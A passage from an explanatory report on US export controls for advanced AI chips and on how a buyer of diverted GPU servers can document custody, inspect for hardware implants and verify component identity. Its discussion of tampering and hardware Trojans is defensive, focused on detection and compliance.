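The buyer shouldn't assume that testing is exempt. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law-firm alert, describes a BIS promise not to pursue people who obtain an advanced Chinese chip solely for technical analysis, but the promise doesn't cover diverted American chips.

Voluntary self-disclosure is a separate step for someone who may have broken the rules themselves. A buyer who kept running the servers for two months after the first doubt has something to disclose, while one who stopped immediately may have nothing to disclose. Disclosure counts in the buyer's favour, and deliberately hiding a significant apparent violation counts against a firm. But BIS gives credit only if it receives the information before an agency has learned substantially the same thing from another source and opened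 an inquiry. Disclosure may therefore come too late if prosecutors are already examining the seller's phone.

A firm has reasons not to disclose. BIS alone decides how much credit to give, the Justice Department can still prosecute, and a false statement in the disclosure is a further violation. The firm has 180 days after its first notification to send a full account, and BIS recommends reviewing five years of transactions for it. The account must include the identities and addresses of everyone involved, plus licences, waybills, packing lists and invoices. A custody record needs nearly the same documents.

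### The warning signs

In May 2025 BIS published eleven warning signs in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It wrote them for sellers vetting a customer. A receiver can apply them in reverse, to each company that held the hardware earlier:

1. The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
2. It received some before then and far more afterwards.
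3. It gives only a residential address, for a quantity no individual would need.
4. It has little or no presence online, or the English and other versions of its website differ suspiciously.
5. The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't establish whether the headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
6. The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, has no business that needs so many chips.
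7. It shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list.
8. The end user's address isn't its own premises but, say, a law office or a virtual office.
9. The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
10. The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
11. A company renting out computing can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

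Hao Global would have shown at least two of these signs, since it was dormant until October 2024 and worked from a vacant office suite. The signs work less well against smugglers who have read them. For example, the false leases that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case would have hidden the tenth sign. Facts that the seller doesn't control, such as the date of incorporation in a public register, give a receiver better evidence.

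BIS's older, general list adds warning signs that a receiver may see on the loading dock, including an abnormal shipping route and packaging that doesn't suit the stated method of shipment. Uncertainty about an item's licence history is also a warning sign on the list, including when the request is for servicing. A repair firm follows this advice if it asks for the papers before working on the machine and declines the job when they are incomplete. If doubts remain after inquiry, BIS tells companies to drop the transaction or submit the facts and wait.

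### Which licence rule applied on which day

The licence-free route through Malaysia and Singapore largely closed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Advanced chips, and the servers containing them, now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to be transferred within one of those countries. BIS considers applications case by case.

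Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report names the parties, the product, the quantity and the date, so BIS will hold a record that could be used to check a seller's account. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments already in transit could proceed under the old rules if they were completed within 30 days. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS may still revise the rule after that.

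Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. BIS's summary lists only the five countries, so a receiver whose hardware came through Dubai should have counsel check the full text.

A shipment to Kuala Lumpur in 2024 may have been a violation at the time, although the rule change two years later doesn't make it one. An older control covers hardware exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included cases where such a company was the indirect purchaser, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. If BIS is right, some servers that stayed in Southeast Asia have a violation in their history, but Morrison Foerster regards BIS's claims about past deployments as contestable.

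The new rule also restricts supplying data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. A data centre can cross the limit after installation just by taking on a customer. Renters' legal position is less certain than owners' because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations.

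The rules for China itself have loosened. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. NVIDIA can now sell the H200 there under licence. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers for domestic use, and a requirement that the final recipient screen its own customers. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

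An H200 in Shenzhen may therefore be legal. Its holder should be able to show the licence, and the receiver should check that it covers this recipient and this quantity, because a real licence for one shipment could easily be used to disguise another.

An H200 smuggled in 2025 doesn't become lawful just because BIS might license one today. There is a precedent in Libya, where BIS kept separate rules for goods that had arrived illegally before the comprehensive US embargo ended in April 2004. Some of those goods still need a licence, and for others the person handling them must report how they arrived.

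### Building a custody ledger

A custody ledger is a table with one row for each interval in which a single party held the goods. Each row gives the dates, the holder, the place, the evidence, the name of whoever confirmed it, and a grade. Each row has to start when the previous one ends, and any days between two documents get their own row. Servers that arrived together may have travelled separately, so the ledger should list them in separate rows wherever their papers diverge.

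| Document | What it can establish | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's shipping record | Which units left, when, and for what address | The manufacturer |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Route, dates, number and weight of packages | The airline or shipping line |
| Customs declarations | What the shipper declared, and where | The customs broker, or the authority if it will answer |
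| Warehouse receipts and gate logs | When the goods came and went | The warehouse operator |
| Data-centre contract and electricity bills | Whether the site could run the servers, and perhaps whether it did | The site's operator |
| Invoices and payment records | Who paid whom | The banks, through counsel |
| Licence, or the stated reason for not needing one | The legal basis for each move | BIS, through counsel |

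The receiver should find contact details for each confirming party independently, rather than use a telephone number printed on the document, and should prefer people who gain nothing from the sale. Weight and power use are useful checks because forgers overlook them. An eight-GPU server weighs roughly 130 kg, so a waybill for sixteen ought to show more than two tonnes. Each server also draws around 10 kW under load, so if a broker claims that sixteen sat in storage, the site's electricity bill shouldn't be as high as if they had been running.

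Invoices need particular care because they record who was billed, not where the goods went. An invoice for a sale to Singapore, for example, is no evidence that the server was ever there. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips' use. According to Head Topics, Singapore's prime minister says that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

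Three grades are enough for the ledger:

- Sealed and witnessed: someone identifiable applied numbered seals and recorded the numbers, and an independent person found the same seals intact at the end. Seals can be defeated, but the intruder has to defeat them.
- Documented only: an independent source confirms who held the goods and where, but nobody can show that the boxes stayed shut.
- Undocumented: nothing confirms the interval, or only the seller vouches for it.

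When two pieces of evidence conflict, the interval should take the lower grade until somebody resolves the conflict. Somebody could have opened the machines during an interval of the second or third grade, but the two grades differ in whether the receiver knows whom to ask or suspect.

### Why a signed end-user form proves little

Sellers of this hardware commonly ask the customer to sign a form naming the end user and promising not to re-export. BIS recommends this form and lets sellers rely on what a customer tells them unless warning signs require them to verify it. The form protects an honest seller and makes a lie easier to prosecute, but it doesn't record where the hardware actually went.

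The seller won't ship without the form, so a smuggler signs it as readily as anyone else. Diverted goods therefore have a signed form about as often as honest goods do, and its presence barely changes the odds of diversion. The prosecuted schemes fit this pattern. The Earthmade indictment alleges false paperwork, and Lenovo had Hsu's assurance about the end user for both orders. A refusal to sign is much more informative, and BIS counts it as a possible warning sign.

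BIS suggests confirming a data centre's attestation through a site visit or an independent auditor, either of which is stronger evidence than a signature. But the Super Micro case involved dummy servers and an allegedly "friendly" auditor, which is a reason for the receiver to choose the auditor and the date of the visit.

### An invented example

A German company buys sixteen H200 servers from a broker. The manufacturer had shipped them on 20 September 2026 to a declared buyer in Malaysia, and they reach Germany on day 71. After a week of telephone calls the ledger looks like this:

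| Days | Length | Holder | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 6 days | Manufacturer, then airline | Seal numbers on the packing list; airline staff found the seals intact | Sealed and witnessed |
| 6–9 | 3 days | Declared buyer's warehouse | Receipt, confirmed by the warehouse operator | Documented only |
| 9–66 | 57 days | Unknown | Broker's letter saying the goods "remained in storage" | Undocumented |
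| 66–71 | 5 days | Freight company | Waybill, confirmed by the airline; plain cartons without seals | Documented only |

The records cover 14 days and leave 57 unaccounted for. An alteration that takes time *t* was possible if any single stretch of unsealed access lasted at least *t*, so documenting more of the 57 days does not rule it out while one such stretch remains. NVIDIA allows about 25 minutes for a routine update of the BMC's firmware. If a malicious rewrite takes about as long, a technician working on one server at a time could alter all sixteen in under seven hours. The three days in the Malaysian warehouse were more than ten times as long as that.

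If the broker now proves that the servers spent all 57 days under intact seals, the undocumented time falls to zero, but the BMC rewrite is still just as possible because the intervals on either side were open. Another lot might spend 70 days under seal and one afternoon unsealed on a loading dock. That afternoon is long enough to rewrite the BMC on several of the servers, even though the lot's total looks far better.

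The length of the gap isn't irrelevant. Reworking the circuit boards of sixteen servers would take equipment and probably days, and 57 days also gives someone time to study the model and practise on it. A long gap widens the range of possible alterations, but the quick ones were already possible. (The 25 minutes is for a genuine update. The server's protections against unsigned firmware may stop a malicious one, however long the technician has.)

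Fresh seals on day 66 wouldn't have repaired the record either, because a seal preserves whatever state the machine is in when somebody applies it. The German company can give its own assurance from day 71, if it seals the cartons and logs access from then on.

The gap also leaves it unclear whether the Malaysian buyer needed a licence to sell the servers. The November rule took effect on day 60. A sale to another local firm on day 20 would not have needed a licence on account of the country, but the same sale on day 63 probably would have. A sale to a firm with a Chinese parent would have needed one on either day. The broker's letter doesn't name a holder or give a date, so it doesn't show which of these happened. The company should ask the broker in writing, through counsel, before anyone opens a carton.

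## Inspecting for added devices before the hardware is switched on

Once BIS has given permission and the lawyer agrees, the German company can open its sixteen cartons. The servers should stay unplugged until the inspection is over, because mains power alone starts the BMC and may also start an added device. The inspector is looking for parts that someone added or swapped by hand. Altered firmware leaves no visible mark, so it needs different tests.

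### What someone could add in a warehouse

An added device could be anything from a tracker dropped into a carton to a counterfeit chip that took years to design. The times below are rough estimates.

| Addition | Time per server | Skill and equipment | Knowledge of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracker in the packaging | Minutes | Almost none | None |
| Device in a spare port or slot | Minutes | A server technician's | Where the ports and slots are |
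| Altered copy of a removable part, such as a network card | Minutes to fit, weeks or more to prepare | A technician to fit it, an engineer to prepare it | How the original part works |
| Extra component soldered to a board | Hours | A soldering bench and a practised hand | Which signals run where and what they mean |
| Altered chip in a genuine-looking package | Hours to fit, months or years to prepare | Chip designers and a factory | Nearly everything about the original chip |

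An attacker can do much of the work of adding a device before the server arrives. Someone who brought sixteen altered network cards to the Malaysian warehouse could have installed them all in an afternoon. A memory interposer, which fits between a memory module and its slot, takes an engineer to build but is quick to install.

Supermicro argues that an outsider couldn't make an added chip communicate with its BMC without "pin-to-pin knowledge" of the motherboard, which the company guards as a trade secret. Supermicro has an interest in saying so, but the argument is somewhat convincing for a warehouse crew in a hurry. It is less convincing for someone who can take a board away and study it, because secrecy would probably only delay them. Engineers already recover circuit designs from finished boards for legitimate reasons, such as replacing obsolete parts. *Automated 3D semantic segmentation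 of PCB X-ray CT images and netlist extraction* (Phoulady, Suleiman and colleagues, 2025) describes work on extracting a board's wiring automatically from X-ray scans.

An intruder may also be able to achieve the same result more easily through firmware than by soldering on a device. Joe FitzPatrick, who trains engineers in hardware security, makes this point in SecuringHardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* and advises most people who ask him for an implant search to spend the money elsewhere.

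### The precedents

US officials have hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted, according to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Reuters reported this in August 2025, in a story carried by The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Five others in the server trade said they knew of the practice and that the trackers were typically in the packaging. Two people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers.

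This is fairly good evidence, although the sources are anonymous and no agency has confirmed the account. Another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers. Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government initiative, and Reuters couldn't establish how often officials had installed trackers. The method dates back to at least 1985, when, according to a court decision, customs officers intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport and installed a tracker under a search warrant. Reuters also found an affidavit in which an alleged smuggler tells another to check servers with H200s for trackers. The message shows that smugglers fear trackers, but it doesn't establish that those servers contained any. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the trackers read data from the machines.

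Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspect diverted servers for trackers. For a receiver, these inspections may matter more than the trackers themselves. A diverted server may well have been opened already for reasons unrelated to espionage, so a scratched screw or a broken sticker is weaker evidence of tampering than it would be on a server from an ordinary distributor. But each inspection also gives someone unlogged access to the hardware.

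The best-documented interceptions were for spying. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article by a department head at the US National Security Agency, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the equipment and sent it on to its original destination. One beacon made contact after several months, and the agency used it to explore the network around the device. The article became public in May 2014. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the equipment in the accompanying photograph as a Cisco router.

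This is the agency's own account, written for colleagues, so there is little reason to doubt that the interceptions happened. As Maass points out in *Core Secrets*, it doesn't explain how agents got hold of the packages. It also doesn't specify whether a beacon was an added component or altered firmware. An inspector with a camera could have found an added component but not altered firmware. The beacon was silent for months, so watching a server's network traffic for a week would probably have missed it.

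The most famous claim about server implants has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese intelligence services had placed malicious chips on Supermicro's motherboards during manufacture. Apple and Amazon denied the parts that concerned them. The Star's *US govt says no reason to doubt Apple, other firms' China hack* (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security said neither it nor Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm then tested what Supermicro called a representative sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro didn't publish the firm's report and Bloomberg stood by its story, but Fleishman's *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (2018) found that no news outlet or security researcher had independently confirmed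 Bloomberg's account. FitzPatrick, responding to the story, wrote that hardware backdoors were technically possible but that "we've never actually seen" one deployed in a server.

### From the carton inwards

Two people should inspect the hardware together, filming the work and logging it as they go, so that the inspection doesn't add another gap to the custody ledger. They should start with the checks that disturb the hardware least.

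#### Seals and packaging

The inspectors compare each seal number with the packing list and look for resealed tape, mismatched foam and second labels. These checks can expose a hurried opening but won't expose a careful one. A caption in the NSA article describes staff opening intercepted packages "carefully", and the agency evidently expected the recipients not to notice. Diverted servers often arrive in plain cartons with no original seals to check. Even then, if fifteen cartons have the same tape and foam and one doesn't, somebody treated that server differently, and the inspectors can open it first.

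#### Weight

Weighing a server will reveal a dummy or missing GPUs, but it is nearly useless for finding a small implant. A five-gram circuit adds about 0.004% to the weight of a 130 kg server, and a different set of cables would change the weight by far more. Weighing removable parts separately works better. A cheap scale can detect an extra five grams in a one-kilogram power supply, but that is only half a percent of its weight, and unmodified units may differ by that much too.

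#### Photographs against a known-good unit

With the lid off, inspectors photograph the interior and each removable part from fixed positions, then compare the pictures with those of a trusted server of the same model and board revision. They may find an unexpected card, an extra wire, a component on a pad that should be empty, or residue from recent soldering. Photographs can't show what is under a heat sink or inside a closed module or chip, and heat sinks cover much of what inspectors would want to see on a GPU baseboard. The Gatekeeper buyers went no further than roughly this step before paying their ransom.

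Software can make the comparison faster. In *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging*, Weiss (2025) trained a model on the images that factories already take of assembled boards. The model locates every visible component, outlines its body and solder pads, and flags anything that differs from the reference boards. In trials it flagged an added wire and a component soldered on top of another. Weiss reports more than 99.3% accuracy, with fewer than 1% of anomalies missed and a false alarm rate below 0.5%.

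Those figures need some caution because the paper is a preprint without peer review, and Weiss works for Cybord.ai, a company in this field. The paper also doesn't specify whether the rates apply to boards or to components. A server motherboard has more than a thousand components, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per component would mean an average of at least five false alarms on each clean board. The part of the system that locates components was also less reliable on dirty boards. Its precision was 96% on pristine boards and 78% on dirty scrap, where more than a fifth of its detections were wrong. Used servers with dust under the fans will presumably fall somewhere in between.

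#### Comparing the boards part by part

FitzPatrick would begin a thorough assessment by inventorying every component and checking it against the most detailed documentation the maker will release. His order-of-magnitude estimate is that a server motherboard has tens of components with firmware, hundreds of other active chips and thousands of passive parts such as resistors. The analyst investigates unexpected modules and wires first, then any extra parts, and then everything else down to the passive components. The work includes removing chips and opening some of their packages, which destroys the board. He expects this to cost six figures, perhaps seven, which could exceed the price of the server.

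Electrical measurement can cover a whole board without destroying it. Every board has a network of copper and capacitors that distributes power to its chips, and this network resists alternating current differently at different frequencies. An added component changes the pattern. In the simplest case the network resonates at

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is its inductance and C its capacitance, so a part that raises the capacitance by 1% lowers the resonance by about 0.5%. The inspector sends in a sweep of frequencies, records how much of each one the board reflects, and compares the curve with a reference curve.

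*There's Waldo* (2025), a paper on this method, describes altering boards in various ways and training a classifier on the measurements. It reports an accuracy of 96.7%, which is the share of all verdicts that were right, not the share of altered boards caught. The classifier also indicates which frequencies revealed the change, which helps an analyst work out what somebody modified. The result may not hold for a GPU baseboard, where a tiny addition would have to stand out among a great many capacitors. A careful intruder can also try to make the change harder to detect. *SenTrojan* (2026), which describes hidden modifications to sensor circuits, notes that a version with minimal component changes disturbs the impedance less.

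#### X-ray

X-rays show what the camera misses, including wiring in the board's inner layers and parts hidden beneath other parts. In FitzPatrick's procedure, the analyst X-rays the whole board and looks for differences from the layout diagrams. Thick metal can obscure the image, so technicians may have to remove the heat sinks, which can damage the GPU. The dense packages that hold a GPU and its memory are also hard to inspect, and *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025) covers Trojans in such packages that are hard to detect with X-rays.

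An X-ray also shows a chip's shape much better than its function, and closer inspection doesn't always reveal what the chip does. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examined four libraries of the standard building blocks engineers use to lay out chips. All four contained pairs of blocks that do different things but look almost the same. In three of them, some pairs had identical patterns of vertical connections, so an image of those connections couldn't distinguish the two blocks even under perfect conditions. Exploiting this resemblance requires changing the chip's design or manufacture. A repackaging crew couldn't do that and could only solder in a chip that somebody else had prepared.

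### Why the reference unit matters

Nearly all of these methods rely on comparison, so the inspector needs a trustworthy reference. Without one, the inspector can't tell from a photograph whether an odd component is an implant or just part of a later board revision. A bad reference is worse than none, because if the comparison server came through the same warehouse and has the same added part, the two will match and the inspector will pass both.

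Inspectors can compare the sixteen servers with one another and look into any extra component found in only one, but this won't reveal a component added to all sixteen. Comparing them with a unit from an authorised seller would solve this, but that unit may cost as much as the server it checks. Photographing another owner's server of the same model would be far cheaper, if the owner allows it. A buyer in China may have trouble finding any unit of a restricted model that wasn't also smuggled.

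One alternative is to calculate the reference from the board's design files. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) simulated the electrical curve of a small board they had designed, then added capacitors to a real one and measured how far the two curves differed. Against the simulation for two capacitors, a genuine board scored 24 on their scale of difference, and boards with five or more capacitors scored above 1,200. Against the simulation for five capacitors, the gap was much smaller: a genuine board scored 21 and a board with two extra capacitors scored 60. A genuine board with seven capacitors scored 170 against its own simulation, higher than the altered board's 60. An inspector would therefore need a separate threshold for each design, set by somebody who knows that design well.

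Safa and colleagues add that a mismatch doesn't by itself prove tampering. Their method also needs the design files, and Supermicro treats its own as trade secrets. Weiss's photographic system uses 20 to 100 reference boards to learn how much untampered units vary. These methods suit a manufacturer, or an agency that can compel one to help, much better than a company that bought sixteen servers from a broker.

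Some protections would have worked only if someone had prepared the server before it left the factory. *TREX-F* (Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) uses X-rays to record the tiny solder flaws that make each board unique, and identified boards with an average accuracy of at least 95%. The tests covered three small boards of the kind hobbyists and developers use. A buyer could check a server this way only if its maker had recorded the board when it was new. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses enclosures whose manufacturing variations generate a cryptographic key, so cutting into the case destroys the key. Unlike an alarm that needs power, such an enclosure could protect a server during shipment. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes antennas that sense changes inside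 a computer case. The German company could install a similar system after the inspection, but it would protect the servers only from then on.

### How many servers to open

A receiver with a hundred servers will want to know whether it can open a few and trust the rest. Suppose that five of the hundred contain an added device, that the inspector chooses twenty at random, and that opening an altered server always reveals the device. The inspector misses all five only if every one of them is among the eighty unopened servers. The chance of that is

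80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

so opening twenty finds at least one altered server with a probability of 68%. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Altered servers in 100 | Chance that opening 20 finds at least one | Servers to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95 |
| 2 | 36% | 78 |
| 5 | 68% | 45 |
| 10 | 90% | 25 |

Sampling can detect indiscriminate tampering but often misses selective tampering. If the inspector opens 45 servers and finds nothing, the lot probably contains fewer than five altered servers, but it could easily contain one, because a sample of that size would miss a single altered server 55% of the time. The 2018 audit of Supermicro's boards has the same weakness. A clean sample is evidence against widespread tampering, but much weaker evidence against tampering with a handful of boards for chosen customers.

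These numbers hold only if the inspector never misses a device in an opened server. If opening an altered server reveals the device only half the time, opening twenty servers gives a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five altered ones, and the inspector has to open ninety for a 95% chance. With one altered server, opening all hundred gives only a 50% chance, and if the inspection can't detect the change at all, opening more servers doesn't help.

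The sample also has to be random. The inspector should draw serial numbers by lot, because accepting the first twenty cartons the seller brings out lets the seller choose the sample. The inspector should also open any machine that looks odd. If the ledger shows that some servers travelled separately, each group needs its own sample, because a clean result for one group is little evidence about another.

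If one of sixteen servers has been altered, opening fifteen gives a 94% chance of finding it, so inspectors who want at least a 95% chance have to open all sixteen. At two hours per server, a pair of inspectors working together would need four working days.

Deciding how thoroughly to inspect the servers is harder. Suppose a quick visual check catches half of added devices and a full laboratory analysis catches all of them, but the company can afford to have only two servers analyzed. If one server is altered, visually checking all sixteen has a 50% chance of finding it, while sending two to the laboratory has a 12.5% chance. If someone altered all sixteen identically and there is no outside reference, comparing them visually finds nothing, but analyzing any one of them in the laboratory reveals the added device. A sensible budget would probably cover a visual check of every server and a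 laboratory analysis of one, chosen at random unless the visual check identifies a more suspicious server.

### When something turns up

Most oddities will have an ordinary explanation. FitzPatrick advises ruling out engineering and business reasons first, since documentation goes out of date and manufacturers substitute compatible chips when prices change. He would then rule out simple fraud, such as counterfeit parts. In one of Weiss's examples, a component seemed to come from the wrong manufacturer because a supplier had mislabelled it. The company can send a photograph of the part to the server's maker and ask whether it belongs there.

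Until there is an answer, the server should stay unplugged and nobody should remove the part. If the part may be a tracker, the company should leave it in place and call its lawyer, because an investigator may have installed it lawfully and removing it could look like an attempt to hide the goods. If it may be an implant, the other fifteen servers should stay unplugged too, and the inspectors should recheck any that already passed, now that they know what to look for.

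## Checking the identity of the server and its GPUs

A serial-number sticker does not prove a server's identity. The dummy servers that the Justice Department described in the Super Micro case had serial-number stickers, possibly with the numbers of working machines that were already in China.

The German company has real machines, but it doesn't yet know whether they are the sixteen H200 servers named in the papers, or whether each still has its original parts. Most of the remaining evidence is electronic, so the company now has to switch the servers on. It should do this on a network with no outside connection. Beforehand, it should replace the seller's drives with a new drive that holds the company's own operating system and NVIDIA driver, because software the seller installed could display a false model name.

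### Layers of identity

A server carries its identity in several places. This table runs from the easiest to falsify to the hardest:

| Layer | What it identifies | What it takes to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Carton label | The box | A printer, or a hair dryer and another box |
| Chassis sticker | The metal case | The same, plus a few minutes with the machine |
| Identity memory on the boards | Each board, and often the server it belongs to | A service program, or a cheap device for writing to memory chips |
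| Serial number and unique identifier reported by the GPU | The GPU and the board it sits on | Altered software on the host, or altered data on the GPU's board |
| Key built into the GPU | The chip | Extracting a secret from the silicon |

The identity memory is a small chip that holds a board's maker, part number and serial number. Technicians may rewrite it for good reasons, such as entering the old server's serial number after replacing a motherboard so that the warranty records still match. Anyone with the program they use can enter a false number just as easily.

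The company can read the GPU's identifying numbers with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver. NVIDIA describes two of them, the serial number and the UUID, as globally unique and immutable. The serial number should match the one printed on the board. The UUID identifies the GPU and isn't printed on any label, so it can't be copied from a sticker. Checking it helps only if the buyer has an earlier record of it, perhaps from a previous owner's monitoring logs. The immutability of both numbers is NVIDIA's own claim, and the machine's administrator controls the driver and operating system that report them, so could falsify what the tool displays.

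A customer who rents computing time sees only what that administrator's system reports, such as a model name and a UUID. An outsider can sometimes see the same information. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, said it had found 32 B300 GPUs in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through an NVIDIA monitoring program that operators sometimes leave open to the internet. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava couldn't establish where the chips physically were. NVIDIA didn't deny the finding, and it is probably right, since an operator has little reason to advertise banned chips it doesn't own, but it still rests on a model name reported by a computer Lava didn't control.

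The built-in key used for attestation is much harder to imitate. NVIDIA introduced it for attestation with the H100 generation, so a buyer of older A100s has to rely on the other layers. The key also covers less of the server than the other layers do. If someone moves a genuine GPU chip to a different board, the key moves with it, and a successful check doesn't verify that board, the network cards or the case. The weaker layers are still worth checking because they identify parts that the key doesn't.

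### Reading a mismatch

Ordinary resale and repair produce many mismatches. If the number on the carton differs from the one on the chassis, somebody has repacked the server, which the German company already knows from the plain cartons. If the number on the chassis sticker differs from the one in the identity memory, a technician may have replaced the motherboard and forgotten to enter the old number, or someone may have relabelled the case.

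The pattern of mismatches among the GPUs is more informative. If none of the eight GPU serial numbers on the manufacturer's parts list for the server is present, the most likely explanation is that someone swapped the whole baseboard, since it moves as a unit and the Gatekeeper network traded baseboards separately. A single mismatch among the eight suggests a repair, or the theft of one good GPU. Outside China, the manufacturer may have made the repair, because NVIDIA usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, and a phone call would confirm whether it did.

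A mismatch between a GPU's sticker and its reported serial number is harder to explain innocently, because NVIDIA intends them to match. A repairer may have reused a heat sink with the old GPU's label on it, or someone may have moved labels to make a different GPU look like the one on the invoice. If the serial number is right but the UUID differs from an old log, that would suggest someone soldered a different chip onto the original board. This inference assumes that the serial number stays with the board and the UUID with the chip, as NVIDIA's descriptions suggest.

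A blank field or repeated number isn't always suspicious. Many server models leave some fields blank, and NVIDIA warns that GPUs on the same board may share a board serial number. A shared board wouldn't explain two separate servers reporting the same chassis number, so the company should compare the numbers from all sixteen servers with one another as well as with the papers.

If every layer agrees and the manufacturer independently confirms the numbers, the machine is probably the one named. A forger who has the original invoice can make the stickers and the identity memory match it, so a match with the seller's list is weaker evidence.

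### What a seller might substitute

A dishonest seller gains most by swapping GPUs. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that traders in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s in November 2026, or about $425,000 per GPU. That was five to six times the US price. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000, which gives sellers a reason to pass on GPUs that they might otherwise have scrapped.

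Buyers may also have to pay before they can check anything. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the Washington Post's reporting from the same market, says traders keep the chips in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only after prepayment. The reporters saw gaming and workstation cards but couldn't verify that the B300 servers were there, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*.

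| Part | Possible substitute | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | A lower model that fits the same board | Memory size and bandwidth |
| GPU | The same model, heavily used | Production date, running time, error counts |
| Host memory | Smaller, slower or mixed modules | Size, speed and serial number in each slot |
| Network cards | An older or slower model | Label against reported identity; measured speed |
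| Drives | Used or smaller drives | The drive's record of hours and data written, which someone may have reset |
| Power supplies | Units with a lower rating | Part number; behaviour under full load |

The documented cases of outright counterfeiting involve gaming cards. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* describes a second-hand card, sold for about $221, whose GPU and memory chips were glued-on plastic. The fake GPU had a date code that pointed to 2030. Such a card fails as soon as someone switches it on. The article also reports that a technician in China found chips from older models, the RTX 3090 or 3080, in three of four RTX 4090s brought to him for repair. These cards are more worrying for a buyer because their chips are real GPUs and can run programs. The technician's sample doesn't show how common the fraud is, since faulty cards are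 the ones that go for repair. Nobody in these reports found a counterfeit H100 or H200.

Some workshops openly separate chips from their boards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a manufacturer that takes the GPU and memory off gaming cards and fits them to new boards designed for servers. The resulting card may work well and the seller may describe it honestly, but the board is no longer NVIDIA's, and no NVIDIA parts list covers this combination of chips and board.

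### The unofficial repair trade

Repair is the most common innocent explanation for a mismatch, and in China it is usually done without the manufacturer. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, is still the most detailed account of the trade. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies there were repairing advanced NVIDIA chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024, and said it now repaired up to 500 a month at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800). The other, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of the original price.

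At those rates the two firms would repair at most 8,400 chips a year. The figures come from businesses that have a reason to exaggerate their workload, although their choice to stay anonymous suggests they weren't only after publicity. The trade is legal in China, and the demand for it makes sense. Industry sources told Reuters that some of these GPUs had been running around the clock for years, and that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. The owners can't turn to NVIDIA, which refuses to service restricted products, including diverted B300 systems, as Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

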